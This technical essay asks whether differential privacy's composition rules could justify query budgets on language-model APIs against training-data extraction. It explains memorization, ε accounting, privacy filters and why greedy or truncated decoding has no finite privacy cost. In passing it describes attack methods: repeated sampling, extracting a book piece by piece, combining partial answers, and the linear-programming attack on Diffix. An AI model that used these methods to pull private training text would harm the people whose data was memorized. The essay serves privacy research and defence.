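# Can differential privacy's composition rules set query budgets that limit training-data extraction from AI model APIs?

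## The basic ideas: extraction, differential privacy and query budgets

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from sensitive records. An analyst who follows it adds enough random noise to each result that no single person's record can change the published result by much. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. Its composition theorems bound the total privacy loss when many results come from the same data.

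Language models raise a related problem because companies train them on very large collections of text, and the models sometimes reproduce parts of it, such as emails, code or pages of novels. Outsiders mostly reach a commercial model through an application programming interface (API). A program sends a prompt, the provider's servers return the model's text, and a secret string called an API key identifies the customer.

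Suppose a provider allows each API key 10,000 requests a day. Does that limit how much training data the key's holder can extract from the model? And could differential privacy justify choosing 10,000 rather than a thousand or a million?

### How a model produces text, and what it memorizes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a decoding rule picks one, and the program appends that token to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product. For a prompt p and a continuation of ℓ tokens y₁, …, y_ℓ,

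q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(y_ℓ | p, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁).

The probability of generating a whole passage is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls quickly as they decrease. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it reproduces a 50-token passage in full about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, this falls to about 0.5%, and at 0.5 to roughly one in 10¹⁵.

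Memorization means that a model gives unusually high probability to a specific text because that text was in its training data. Extraction means getting the model to output the memorized text, verbatim or nearly so. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) treats memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Researchers usually test for extraction by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checking whether it outputs the other 50 (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026).

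Fifty tokens, or about 37 words, is also the shortest match that Cooper accepts as evidence of extraction, because a model can too easily produce shorter matches by accident. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training set. It compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data with 5,000 from entries newer than that data. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction came from the text being predictable. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single unseen passage behind the 0.04% turned out to contain training text. A test for extraction must also rule out copying from the prompt, as when a user types the first line of a *Harry Potter*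 novel and tells a chatbot to repeat it.

Some extraction leaves no such doubt. Cooper and others extracted a near-verbatim copy of an entire *Harry Potter* book, over 300 pages, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. But a model can also memorize text that will never appear in its output. They found that the same model gave some book passages probabilities of around 10⁻²¹, which was still higher than for any passage in a comparable book published after training. This is good evidence that the model memorized those passages, but no realistic number of queries would extract them. They therefore propose to call a text "extractably memorized" only if a fixed procedure almost certainly produces it within a stated number of queries. This definition already includes a query budget, before anyone proposes one as a defence.

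### What an outsider sees through an API

The outsider controls the prompt and sees the text that comes back. Some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and some let customers adjust the decoding rule. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) compared several interfaces in *Beyond Indistinguishability*. OpenAI's GPT-5 offered neither probabilities nor control over decoding, and Anthropic's Claude offered only control over decoding. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service returned the top five token probabilities, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini returned the top twenty; all three allowed some control over decoding.

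The control usually covers two settings. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, so a low value makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k = 1, the model always outputs the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding. If every token of a memorized passage is the most likely one at its position, one request with greedy decoding returns the passage with certainty, whereas random sampling might need hundreds of requests. Returned probabilities also help an attacker, because they show how close the model is to continuing a passage correctly even when the sampled text is wrong. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of disclosure, since two customers who each send 1,000 may learn very different amounts.

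### What differential privacy guarantees

Let M be a randomized procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) bounds the privacy loss. The presence of one record can raise the probability of an output by at most about 10% at ε = 0.1, a factor of 2.7 at ε = 1, and a factor of 148 at ε = 5. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs, so it is a property of the procedure, not of any particular dataset. Finding one output harmless therefore doesn't show that the inequality holds.

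Some authors take "differ in one record" to mean that one record is replaced with another, while others take it to mean that one record is added or removed. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) notes that ε differs by a factor of two between these conventions, so comparing two published values can mislead if the convention isn't taken into account. Adding or removing a record suits training data better, because it compares the actual model with one trained without the text. Deciding what counts as a record is harder for text than for a table of patients, since it could be a sequence of tokens, a document or everything one person wrote.

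The slack δ (delta) has to be tiny. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, show why with a procedure that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full. Changing any one record shifts the probability of any set of outputs by at most 1/n, so the procedure meets the definition with δ = 1/n, even at ε = 0. Yet it publishes someone's full record every time it runs. They conclude that δ should stay below about ε²/n, which for a million records and ε = 1 means less than one in a million.

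Differential privacy guarantees that observers reach nearly the same conclusions whether or not the procedure used a given person's record, whatever else they know. They can still learn things about that person. In Kasiviswanathan and Smith's illustration, an insurer reads a study linking smoking to lung disease and raises the premium of a smoker called Alice. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because her premium would rise even if she took no part in the study. The same limit applies to text. Liu and colleagues point out that differential privacy restricts how much training on a text raises the chance of reproducing it, whereas extraction depends on how high that chance is overall. A guarantee about one document therefore gives little protection to a famous line that the model would have learned from many others.

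### An example: a count with noise

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1. The hospital draws a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, whose density at x is (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|), and adds it to the count.

If the true count is 120 with Alice's record and 119 without it, the probability density of a published value y is proportional to e^(−ε|y − 120|) with her record and e^(−ε|y − 119|) without it. The distances from y to 120 and to 119 never differ by more than 1, so neither density can exceed the other by more than a factor of e^ε, as the definition of differential privacy requires when δ = 0.

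At ε = 1 the noise stays within 3 of zero about 95% of the time, so the published figure is still useful. Suppose an observer has every other patient's file and knows that Alice has diabetes, but not whether she is a patient at this hospital. Trying to work out whether her record is in the data is called membership inference. The observer knows that the true count is 120 if Alice is a patient and 119 if she is not. A published figure of 121.3 is e times (about 2.7 times) as likely if the count is 120 as if it is 119, while 119.5 is equally likely in both cases. No published figure can change the odds that Alice is a patient by more than a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, so an observer who starts at 50% ends between 27% and 73%, and one who starts at 10% ends at 23% at most.

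Larger values of ε give much weaker protection. Ted's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* shows that at ε = 5, an attacker's suspicion can rise from 10% to 94%. With no noise, a published count of 120 makes the attacker certain, so no finite ε describes that release.

Once the noisy count is released, people can compute anything from it without further privacy loss, as long as they don't go back to the patients' files. This rule is called post-processing.

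### Privacy budgets and query budgets

If the hospital answers a second question from the same files, it loses more privacy, and in the simplest version of the composition rule the two values of ε add up. A privacy budget is a cap on the total. If the budget is ε = 1 and each answer uses 0.1, the hospital stops after ten answers. The size of the budget is a matter of judgement. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) suggests first deciding how likely an adversary may become to learn something sensitive, then working back to ε. The US standards agency NIST has published guidance on judging the resulting guarantees, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

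A query budget caps requests or tokens, but by itself it guarantees nothing about privacy. The hospital could calculate its query budget by dividing its privacy budget by the privacy loss from each answer, because it knew that loss. By the same simple addition of losses, a provider that wanted to justify 10,000 requests under a total of ε = 10 would need each answer to have a privacy loss of at most 0.001. Adding noise to the answers or during the model's training could make that possible. An ordinary model's answers have no known limit on privacy loss, which is the problem with the proposal to apply differential privacy's composition rules to APIs.

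Current API limits were not derived from differential privacy. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Google's Gemini API documentation describe limits that count similar things for similar reasons.

| Provider | Main units | Level at which limits apply | Stated purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests and tokens, per minute or per day | Organization and project | Preventing abuse, fair access, managing server load |
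| Anthropic | Requests, input tokens and output tokens, per minute; monthly spending | Organization | Preventing abuse, managing capacity, avoiding overspending, fair distribution |
| Google | Requests per minute and per day; input tokens per minute | Project | Fair use, preventing abuse, system performance |

None of these purposes concerns training data. OpenAI's example of abuse is someone flooding the API to overload it. Anthropic's default input limit excludes input tokens that are already cached, which makes sense for limiting computing load but not for limiting disclosure. None of the three sets its main limits per key, so a customer's five keys in one project share a single allowance.

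The allowances are also large compared with what extraction needs. In November 2026, an organization on Anthropic's Start tier could send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests and receive up to 100,000 output tokens a minute. It could therefore get 2,000 answers of 50 tokens every minute, or 2.9 million a day, unless it first reached the tier's $500 monthly spending cap. Cooper and colleagues treated 100,000 attempts as a realistic budget for extracting a passage, which would take 50 minutes at this rate.

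### Three meanings of "decomposed"

People care about request limits partly because an attacker can split one forbidden request into many permitted ones. "Decomposed" can describe three different activities, and a request limit affects each differently.

An attacker may send the same opening lines of a private email over and over, with random sampling switched on, until the model happens to continue it correctly. Each request is an attempt to extract the whole target, and most yield nothing. A cap on queries directly limits the number of attempts.

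The attacker can also extract a long text in pieces, asking for a paragraph, then feeding it back as the next prompt and asking for what follows. Each request succeeds and returns a little more of the text. At 50 tokens per request, a book of 100,000 words takes about 2,700 requests, so under a daily cap of 10,000 requests an attacker could extract three such books a day if the model has memorized them well.

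In the remaining case, an attacker assembles a fact from partial answers, none of which contains it. Databases had this problem long before language models did. An attacker could ask the hospital for the exact number of patients with diabetes, then for the number not counting Alice, and subtract to learn whether she has it. With a language model, the attacker might ask about a person's employer, home town and year of birth, which together identify someone whom no single answer would. The attacker may never see 50 consecutive tokens of training text, so the standard test for extraction would not detect the leak.

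## How composition adds up privacy loss over many queries

Noise on a published count hides Alice's record only as long as the hospital limits how often it answers. Suppose the hospital adds fresh Laplace noise with ε = 0.1 every time someone asks how many patients have diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, so one answer is typically off by about 14. The errors are positive as often as negative, so they tend to cancel when an attacker averages the answers. Averaging k answers divides the standard deviation by √k, which brings it down to 1.4 after 100 answers and 0.14 after 10,000. With 10,000 answers, rounding the average to the nearest whole number gives the exact count more than 99.9% of the time. The attacker can then find the count without Alice in the same way and subtract it from the full count to learn whether she has diabetes.

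The hospital could store its first answer and return it whenever someone repeats the question. That stops an attacker from averaging the answers to identical questions, but the attacker can still ask for the same number in other words, or ask different questions about overlapping groups of patients.

### Reconstructing a database from noisy counts

Three years before differential privacy was introduced, Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, worked out how much noise is too little to protect privacy. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, explain the result with a dataset of n people. The attacker knows everything about them except one secret bit each, such as whether they have diabetes. For each query, the attacker picks a group by its known attributes and asks how many people in it have the secret bit set.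 Every answer is wrong by at most E.

In the simplest attack, the attacker asks about all 2ⁿ possible groups, then picks any list of diagnoses that fits every answer to within E. Such a list is wrong about at most 4E people. If it were wrong about more, it would miss more than 2E people who have diabetes or wrongly include more than 2E who don't. The attacker has asked about that group, and its guessed and true counts differ by more than 2E, so they can't both lie within E of the answer. Even if each answer may be off by 5% of n, the attacker therefore gets at least 80% of the diagnoses right.

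For 100 patients this takes about 10³⁰ questions, which is too many to ask. Dinur and Nissim's other attack uses random questions, and the number it needs grows only in proportion to n. It finds the diagnoses by linear programming, a fast, standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. With high probability, it is wrong about at most a constant times E² people. That is useful to the attacker only if E² is well below n, so the noise threshold is on the order of √n. **If the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker can reconstruct nearly the whole column of secrets.** For 10,000 patients, √n is 100, or 1% of the dataset.

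Noise above the threshold defeats this attack but does not make the data private. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues describe a data holder who picks a random half of the records and answers every question using only that half, scaling up the results. No attacker can reconstruct 75% of the secret bits, because half of them are not used in any answer. Yet the answers may expose everything about the people in the chosen half.

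### The attack on Diffix

Diffix, a product sold by Aircloak, sat between analysts and a sensitive database. It added noise to every count and allowed unlimited queries. To keep analysts from averaging away the noise by repeating a query, Diffix based the noise on the query's text and the records it covered. It also restricted mathematical operators to make queries harder to reword, and it suppressed small counts. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

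Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, describe how they won with a version of the linear programming attack. They wanted to find out which loans in a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank had status "C", and they already knew the client numbers. Asking about random groups was hard because Diffix added a layer of noise for every condition in a query, and describing a random group normally takes many conditions. To get around this, they wrote queries that multiplied the client number by a prime, raised the result to a fractional power and included the client if a certain digit met a condition. These groups were random enough for the attack, and each query needed little text.

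The attack used 3,500 queries about 73 clients, and Diffix added noise with a standard deviation of 4 to its answers. The linear program recovered all 73 loan statuses correctly, and it did equally well on three other ranges of 110, 130 and 142 clients. The noise was below Dinur and Nissim's √n threshold in every case, since √73 is about 8.5 and √142 is about 12. The attack used more queries than it needed. In simulations with 100 records and the same noise, about 1,150 queries gave 95% accuracy and 2,050 gave 99%.

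Aircloak said it had fixed the weakness, but *Diffix Elm* (2022), which covers a later version, still describes an attack of this type for tables with a text column of randomly assigned identifiers. Changes to the query language make it harder to choose suitable queries, but they don't limit how much an attacker can learn in total by asking many of them. To set that limit, the data holder needs to know how much each answer can reveal and how these amounts combine.

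### The basic rule

Suppose the hospital gives k answers, and that answer i comes from a procedure Mᵢ that is εᵢ-differentially private whatever the earlier answers were. Let D be the data with Alice's record and D′ the data without it. The probability of a whole series of answers y₁, …, yₖ is

Pr[M₁(D) = y₁] × Pr[M₂(D) = y₂ | y₁] × … × Pr[Mₖ(D) = yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁].

Divide this by the same product for D′. Each factor in the first product is at most e^εᵢ times its counterpart in the second, so the ratio of the products is at most

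e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ × … × e^εₖ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ).

The values of ε therefore add up, which is called sequential composition, or often basic composition. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) proves this for independent procedures, and the conditional probabilities above extend the proof to an attacker who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The attacker's method of choosing cancels out of the ratio because it depends on the answers, not on the files. If the procedures also have slacks δᵢ, these add up too.

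The basic rule's total cannot be lowered without changing the kind of guarantee. Steinke shows this with k counts that each fall by one when Alice's record is removed. If the noise is positive in every answer computed with her record, each answer favours D over D′ by the full factor e^ε, and the whole series does so by e^(kε). The basic rule has to cover this case, even though its probability is only 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in 10³⁰ for 100 answers.

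### Advanced composition

A data holder willing to ignore events of some tiny probability δ′ can prove a smaller bound on the total privacy loss, because the loss from each answer is random. This loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probabilities under D and D′. Some answers make it look as if Alice's record is in the data, and others as if it isn't. With an ε-differentially private procedure, the loss always lies between −ε and ε, but Steinke shows that its average is at most ε²/2. Over k answers, the average total is then at most kε²/2, and the spread around it grows with √k, as in a random walk.

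The advanced composition theorem turns this into a guarantee. As Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, state it, k answers that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together differentially private with

total ε = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1) and total δ = kδ + δ′.

If ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, then ln(1/δ′) is about 11.5. For 100 answers, the first term is √2303 × 0.1, or about 4.8, and the second is 100 × 0.1 × 0.105, or about 1.05. The total is about 5.9, compared with 10 under the basic rule. For 10 answers, the advanced formula gives about 1.6 and the basic rule gives 1. Both bounds are valid, so the data holder can use whichever is smaller. With these numbers, the advanced bound is smaller from 29 answers onwards.

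The slack, δ, also adds up over queries. If each of 10,000 answers has δ = 10⁻⁶, the total δ is at least 0.01, far above the level that Kasiviswanathan and Smith recommend for a dataset of a million records.

For a fixed total guarantee, basic composition requires noise proportional to the number of questions k, whereas advanced composition requires noise that grows only with √k. For n questions about n people, advanced composition therefore requires noise proportional to √n, which matches Dinur and Nissim's threshold, the level at which the linear programming attack starts to fail. So the bound can't be improved much for questions of this kind.

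### Rényi accounting

Advanced composition keeps only one number, ε, for each answer, and loses accuracy by doing so. Rényi accounting keeps more information about how the privacy loss varies. If P is the distribution of an answer with Alice's record and Q its distribution without it, the Rényi divergence of order λ > 1 is

D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln E[(P(y)/Q(y))^(λ−1)], with y drawn from P.

For λ close to 1, the Rényi divergence of order λ is close to the average privacy loss, and larger values of λ give more weight to rare answers with a large loss. The expectation of a product of independent terms is the product of their expectations, so for any fixed λ the divergences of successive answers add up exactly. The data holder adds the divergences and converts the total to an ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee only at the end. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) set out this approach.

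A convenient special case is concentrated differential privacy, which requires the divergence to be at most ρλ for every λ, so that a single number ρ describes the procedure. An ε-differentially private answer has ρ = ε²/2 at most. A count with normally distributed (Gaussian) noise of standard deviation σ has ρ = 1/(2σ²). This matters because Gaussian noise has no finite ε when δ = 0: its privacy loss is usually small but has no upper limit. The values of ρ add up, and a total of ρ gives

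total ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The table compares the three rules for answers with ε = 0.1 each and a total slack of 10⁻⁵.

| Number of answers | Basic rule | Advanced composition | Concentrated differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 26 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 153 | 98 |

Better accounting helps most in the middle rows. By 10,000 answers, all three totals are too large to give a meaningful guarantee. *Renyi Differential Privacy* proves its own version of advanced composition only where kε² is at most ln(1/δ), a condition that holds here for up to about 1,150 answers. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015) found the exact bound that applies when only each procedure's ε and δ are known. They also constructed procedures that reach this bound, so a new theorem could make the totals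 much smaller only by using more information about the answers.

If Diffix had added independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 4 to each count, each count would have had ρ = 1/32. Cohen and Nissim's 3,500 queries would then have added up to a ρ of about 109 and a total ε of about 180. Under a budget of ε = 10 with δ = 10⁻⁵, which is already lax, Diffix would have stopped after 49 answers.

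If a provider wants to allow 10,000 requests under a total ε of 10, the basic rule requires each answer to have an ε of at most 0.001. With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, advanced composition raises this limit to about 0.0157, and concentrated differential privacy raises it to about 0.0176. Even at the highest of these limits, no training record may change the probability of any answer by more than about 1.8%. The total isn't a strong guarantee, since an ε of 10 allows one record to change the probability of a set of answers by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

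### Questions and costs that depend on earlier answers

Attackers rarely write all their questions in advance, and both the basic and the advanced theorem still hold when each question depends on earlier answers. But Rogers and colleagues pointed out that the standard theorems require the number of answers and the ε of each to be fixed beforehand. They give the example of an analyst who keeps asking until a noisy answer exceeds some threshold. The questions could continue indefinitely, so no ε chosen at the start covers the whole series.

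They proposed two tools for such cases. A privacy filter takes a budget at the start and, before each new answer, either allows it or ends the session, so that the whole session stays within the budget. A privacy odometer has no budget and instead reports a running upper bound on the privacy loss. Except with probability δ, this bound must hold at every moment of the session at once. An API provider would use a filter to cut off a customer and an odometer to monitor one.

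With the basic rule, both tools add up the ε of each answer actually given. Rogers and colleagues proved that this works even when the analyst chooses each ε based on earlier answers. They also proved that the advanced composition formula can't simply be applied to ε values chosen this way. The advanced bound holds with high probability after a number of answers fixed in advance, but an analyst who sees the answers as they arrive might stop, or ask for a more accurate answer, just when the loss happens to be unusually high.

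Their own filter avoided the problem at the price of larger constants. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) improved on it, and Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, then matched the rate of advanced composition, constants included. For procedures with δ = 0, their filter stops before

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σεᵢ²) + ½Σεᵢ²

would exceed the budget. Under a budget of ε = 10 with δ = 10⁻⁵, it allows 310 answers at ε = 0.1 each, and the basic rule allows 100. The analyst can instead mix cheap and expensive answers in any order, deciding along the way. Odometers remain slightly less efficient than filters, and Rogers and colleagues proved that in some cases this is unavoidable.

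The most precise accounting methods, which track the entire distribution of the privacy loss, are harder to use when queries are chosen adaptively. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, studied the obvious filter, which computes the exact total for the answers given so far and compares it with the budget. For most realistic sets of queries, an attacker who chooses each query's privacy loss based on earlier answers can push the true loss over the budget. The session still satisfies differential privacy, but with ε and δ larger by a factor that grows only polylogarithmically (as a power of a logarithm) with the number of rounds, 1/ε and 1/δ. Filters for basic composition and Rényi accounting keep the loss within the budget.

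An API customer may also have several sessions open at once and use an answer from one to decide what to ask in another. Vadhan and Wang's *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) proved that composition still holds for systems with δ = 0 when an attacker interleaves questions to them in any order, with the same optimal bound as for one-shot answers. Its bound for δ > 0 was worse than the basic rule. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022) proved the optimal bound for δ > 0, as well as optimal bounds for Rényi and concentrated differential privacy. Because the order and timing of requests don't change the bound, a data holder can analyse each system separately and combine the results, as *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (2023) points out.

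### What an attacker gains by splitting a question

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Alice is in the hospital's files, and the hospital caps the total ε at 1. The attacker can ask one question at ε = 1, ten at ε = 0.1 or a thousand at ε = 0.001. Under the basic composition rule, the bound is the same in all three cases: an attacker who starts out 50% sure that Alice is in the files can end up at most 73% sure. The bound holds whether the attacker combines the answers by averaging, subtraction, linear programming or a method not yet invented, because combining answers is post-processing, which adds nothing to the privacy loss.

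Splitting ε across many queries can even make the resulting estimate less accurate. One count at ε = 1 has noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. If the same count is asked for a thousand times at ε = 0.001, each answer has noise with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and their average is off by about 45. Under concentrated differential privacy, the total ε for the thousand answers is only about 0.15, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

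An attacker can learn more by asking more questions at the same ε per answer. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 can reveal more than one, and the hospital counts them as a total of ε = 1 under the basic rule. Composition limits the attacker's total gain. This makes it attractive against decomposed queries, because the limit covers repeated attempts, consecutive pieces of a text and scattered clues without anyone having to recognize which of them the attacker is collecting.

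Answers that reveal private information only in combination would be hard to recognize. Steinke describes an employer who regularly receives the number of employees in treatment for cancer. The figure isn't about anyone in particular, but if it rises on the day someone joins the company, the employer learns that person's diagnosis. A reviewer who looked at the two counts would find nothing to block. A privacy ledger avoids this problem by recording a guaranteed limit on how much each answer could reveal about any record, regardless of the answer's content.

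The drawback is that harmless questions cost as much as harmful ones. A researcher who asks for a hundred ordinary statistics uses up the same budget as an attacker who asks a hundred questions aimed at Alice. It's tempting to charge less for answers that turn out to reveal little, and Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (2026), in *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers*, show that the savings could be enormous. They constructed a series of releases in which roughly one answer in a thousand reveals anything at all. A filter that looks at the actual answers can stop as soon as that happens. With a budget of ε = 1 it allows at least 415 answers on average, while a filter that knows only which procedures produced the answers allows fewer than two. (The average leaves out the longest sessions, up to a fraction δ of the total, because differential privacy puts no limit on the loss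 in those.)

When the decision to stop answering depends on earlier answers, stopping can itself reveal information. The privacy guarantee therefore has to cover the complete record of questions and answers, for every strategy an attacker might use, as *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (2026) requires. Taylor and colleagues report that natural-looking rules based on the actual privacy loss can fail to provide this guarantee. They also proved that a filter cannot be both useful and valid for every series of releases if it applies a fixed rule to only the loss so far and the procedures still to come. A provider who wanted to count only answers that looked like training data against the budget would have to solve this problem first. Most existing filters count the guaranteed bound on the loss instead of the actual loss.

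### The premises

The composition theorems hold against any attacker, regardless of computing power or outside knowledge, provided the data holder meets three conditions.

1. **Each answer is randomized.** The noise must be fresh for each new computation, and the attacker must not be able to predict it. An exact count has no finite ε, and one such answer makes the total infinite however small the other costs are.

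2. **Each answer has a proven finite ε**, or a proven (ε, δ) or Rényi bound. Adding some noise and finding that known attacks fail is not enough. Diffix added noise to every answer, and its restrictions looked reasonable until someone thought of using the digits of client numbers.

3. **All answers about the data go on one ledger.** If the hospital keeps two ledgers for the same files, each capped at ε = 1, the bound for someone with access to both is 2. The same goes for users who pool their answers.

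A provider that counts API requests knows how many entries the ledger would have, but not what to write in each one.

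## Why an ordinary model answer has no finite privacy cost

To assign a privacy cost to an answer, the provider would have to compare the model it deployed with one trained the same way on the same data minus a single record. The cost has to cover the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities for the same answer, across all possible training sets, records and prompts.

Suppose the record is a message in which Alice says her scan is on Friday, and someone prompts the model with "Alice's scan is on". For simplicity, assume that only three tokens have nonzero probability. The model trained with the message gives Friday 0.5, Monday 0.3 and Tuesday 0.2. The model trained without it gives Friday 0.2, Monday 0.5 and Tuesday 0.3. The decoding rule determines how much the answer "Friday" reveals.

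| Decoding rule | Chance of "Friday" with the message | Chance without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0 | infinite |
| Top-p, p = 0.7 | 0.625 | 0 | infinite |
| Temperature 1, all tokens kept | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Temperature 0.5, all tokens kept | 0.658 | 0.105 | 6.25 |

### Greedy decoding and truncated sampling

Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same weights, prompt, settings and numerical environment, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. In the example, the output therefore has probability 1 under one model and 0 under the other. Differential privacy then requires 1 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ, which no finite ε satisfies unless δ = 1. Setting δ = 1 gives no privacy guarantee, because every procedure then meets the definition, including one that publishes the whole training set.

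Even a small difference between the two models can change the greedy answer. If Friday and Monday are nearly tied, Alice's message may raise Friday's probability from 0.499 to 0.501, changing the answer from Monday to Friday. When both models have the same top token, the answer reveals nothing about her message. But differential privacy's guarantee must hold for every record and every prompt, so a single changed answer rules out a finite ε.

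The randomness in training, such as random initial weights and a random order of the data, isn't the fresh noise that the composition theorems need, because the provider draws it once and every later answer comes from the same weights. With a different random seed, the model trained without the message might also have answered "Friday", but no one has proved that this randomness hides a record even once.

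Top-k sampling picks at random from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling picks from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both set the probability of every other token to exactly zero. *InvisibleInk* (Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta, 2025) shows that this breaks the privacy guarantee, because one record can make a token "jump out" of the top k. The token's probability then drops from a positive number to zero, which makes the privacy loss infinite. *InvisibleInk* is about private documents placed in a prompt, but the same argument applies to training data.

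A small δ could be enough if the tokens at the cutoff were always extremely unlikely, but in the example δ would have to be at least 0.625. Even a token with a probability of 0.001 would need a δ of 0.001, which is a thousand times larger than one in a million. The model also applies the cutoff again at every token.

The same mistake has occurred in a published dataset. *Privacy Assessment of De-identified Opal Data* (2017) examined counts of trips made with Opal, the public transport card of New South Wales. The release procedure added Laplace noise to counts but left zeros unchanged. A count of one could therefore be published as a value that a count of zero could never produce. Anyone who saw that value would know at least one matching record existed, despite the noise on all the other counts.

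Interfaces that return token probabilities have a similar problem. If the API reports 0.5 for Friday and the model without Alice's message would have reported 0.2, the reported number distinguishes the two models with certainty, even when the sampled token doesn't.

### Sampling at a temperature and the exponential mechanism

If the model samples from its whole vocabulary, every token keeps some probability and the ratio is finite. The procedure then looks much like a standard tool of differential privacy, the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced in 2007. It handles questions whose answer is a choice instead of a number. Suppose a hospital wants to name its most common diagnosis. It gives each diagnosis w a score u(w), such as its number of patients, and picks w with probability proportional to

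exp(ε · u(w) / 2Δ),

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the most that one record can change any score. High scores usually win, but the choice is random enough to be ε-differentially private.

A language model computes a score ℓ(w), called a logit, for every token and picks w with probability proportional to exp(ℓ(w)/T), where T is the temperature. This matches the exponential mechanism's formula if ε = 2Δ/T. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) used this to give a formal guarantee for a system that paraphrases text.

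The bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let ℓ be the logits with Alice's record and ℓ′ the logits without it, and assume that they differ by at most Δ for every token. The probability of token w is

P(w) = exp(ℓ(w)/T) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(ℓ(v)/T) over all tokens v.

Removing the record changes the numerator by a factor of at most e^(Δ/T). It changes each term of Z by at most the same factor, so it changes Z by at most that factor too. In the worst case the numerator rises while Z falls, which gives

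P(w) / P′(w) ≤ e^(Δ/T) × e^(Δ/T) = e^(2Δ/T).

The loss per token is therefore at most 2Δ/T. Yang and Zhu (2026) prove this in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* for AI agents that consult a company's database. They then add up the per-token losses by basic composition, so an answer of L tokens has an ε of at most 2ΔL/T.

With Δ = 1, T = 1 and 500 tokens, the bound on ε is 1,000. This allows one record to change the probability of an answer by a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, so it provides no meaningful guarantee. Concentrated accounting lowers the total to about 357 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which is still far too large to be useful.

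A provider could try to make the bound meaningful by raising the temperature. For a 500-token answer with a total ε of 1, Δ = 1 would require T = 1,000. At that temperature, a token whose logit is 20 points higher than another's is only 2% more likely to appear, so the output would be close to random tokens. At an ordinary temperature of 1, Δ would have to be 0.001. Under the basic rule, the budget of 10,000 requests with a total ε of 10 allows each answer an ε of only 0.001, which would require Δ = 0.000001 at the same temperature.

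Lower temperatures make the bound worse. In the table, halving T squares the ratio for "Friday". As T approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity and sampling turns into greedy decoding. If an API lets customers set the temperature, they would also be setting the privacy loss of their queries.

### Why nobody knows Δ

All of these figures depend on an assumed value of Δ, as does Yang and Zhu's proof. For a neural network trained in the ordinary way, no one has proven a value small enough to be useful.

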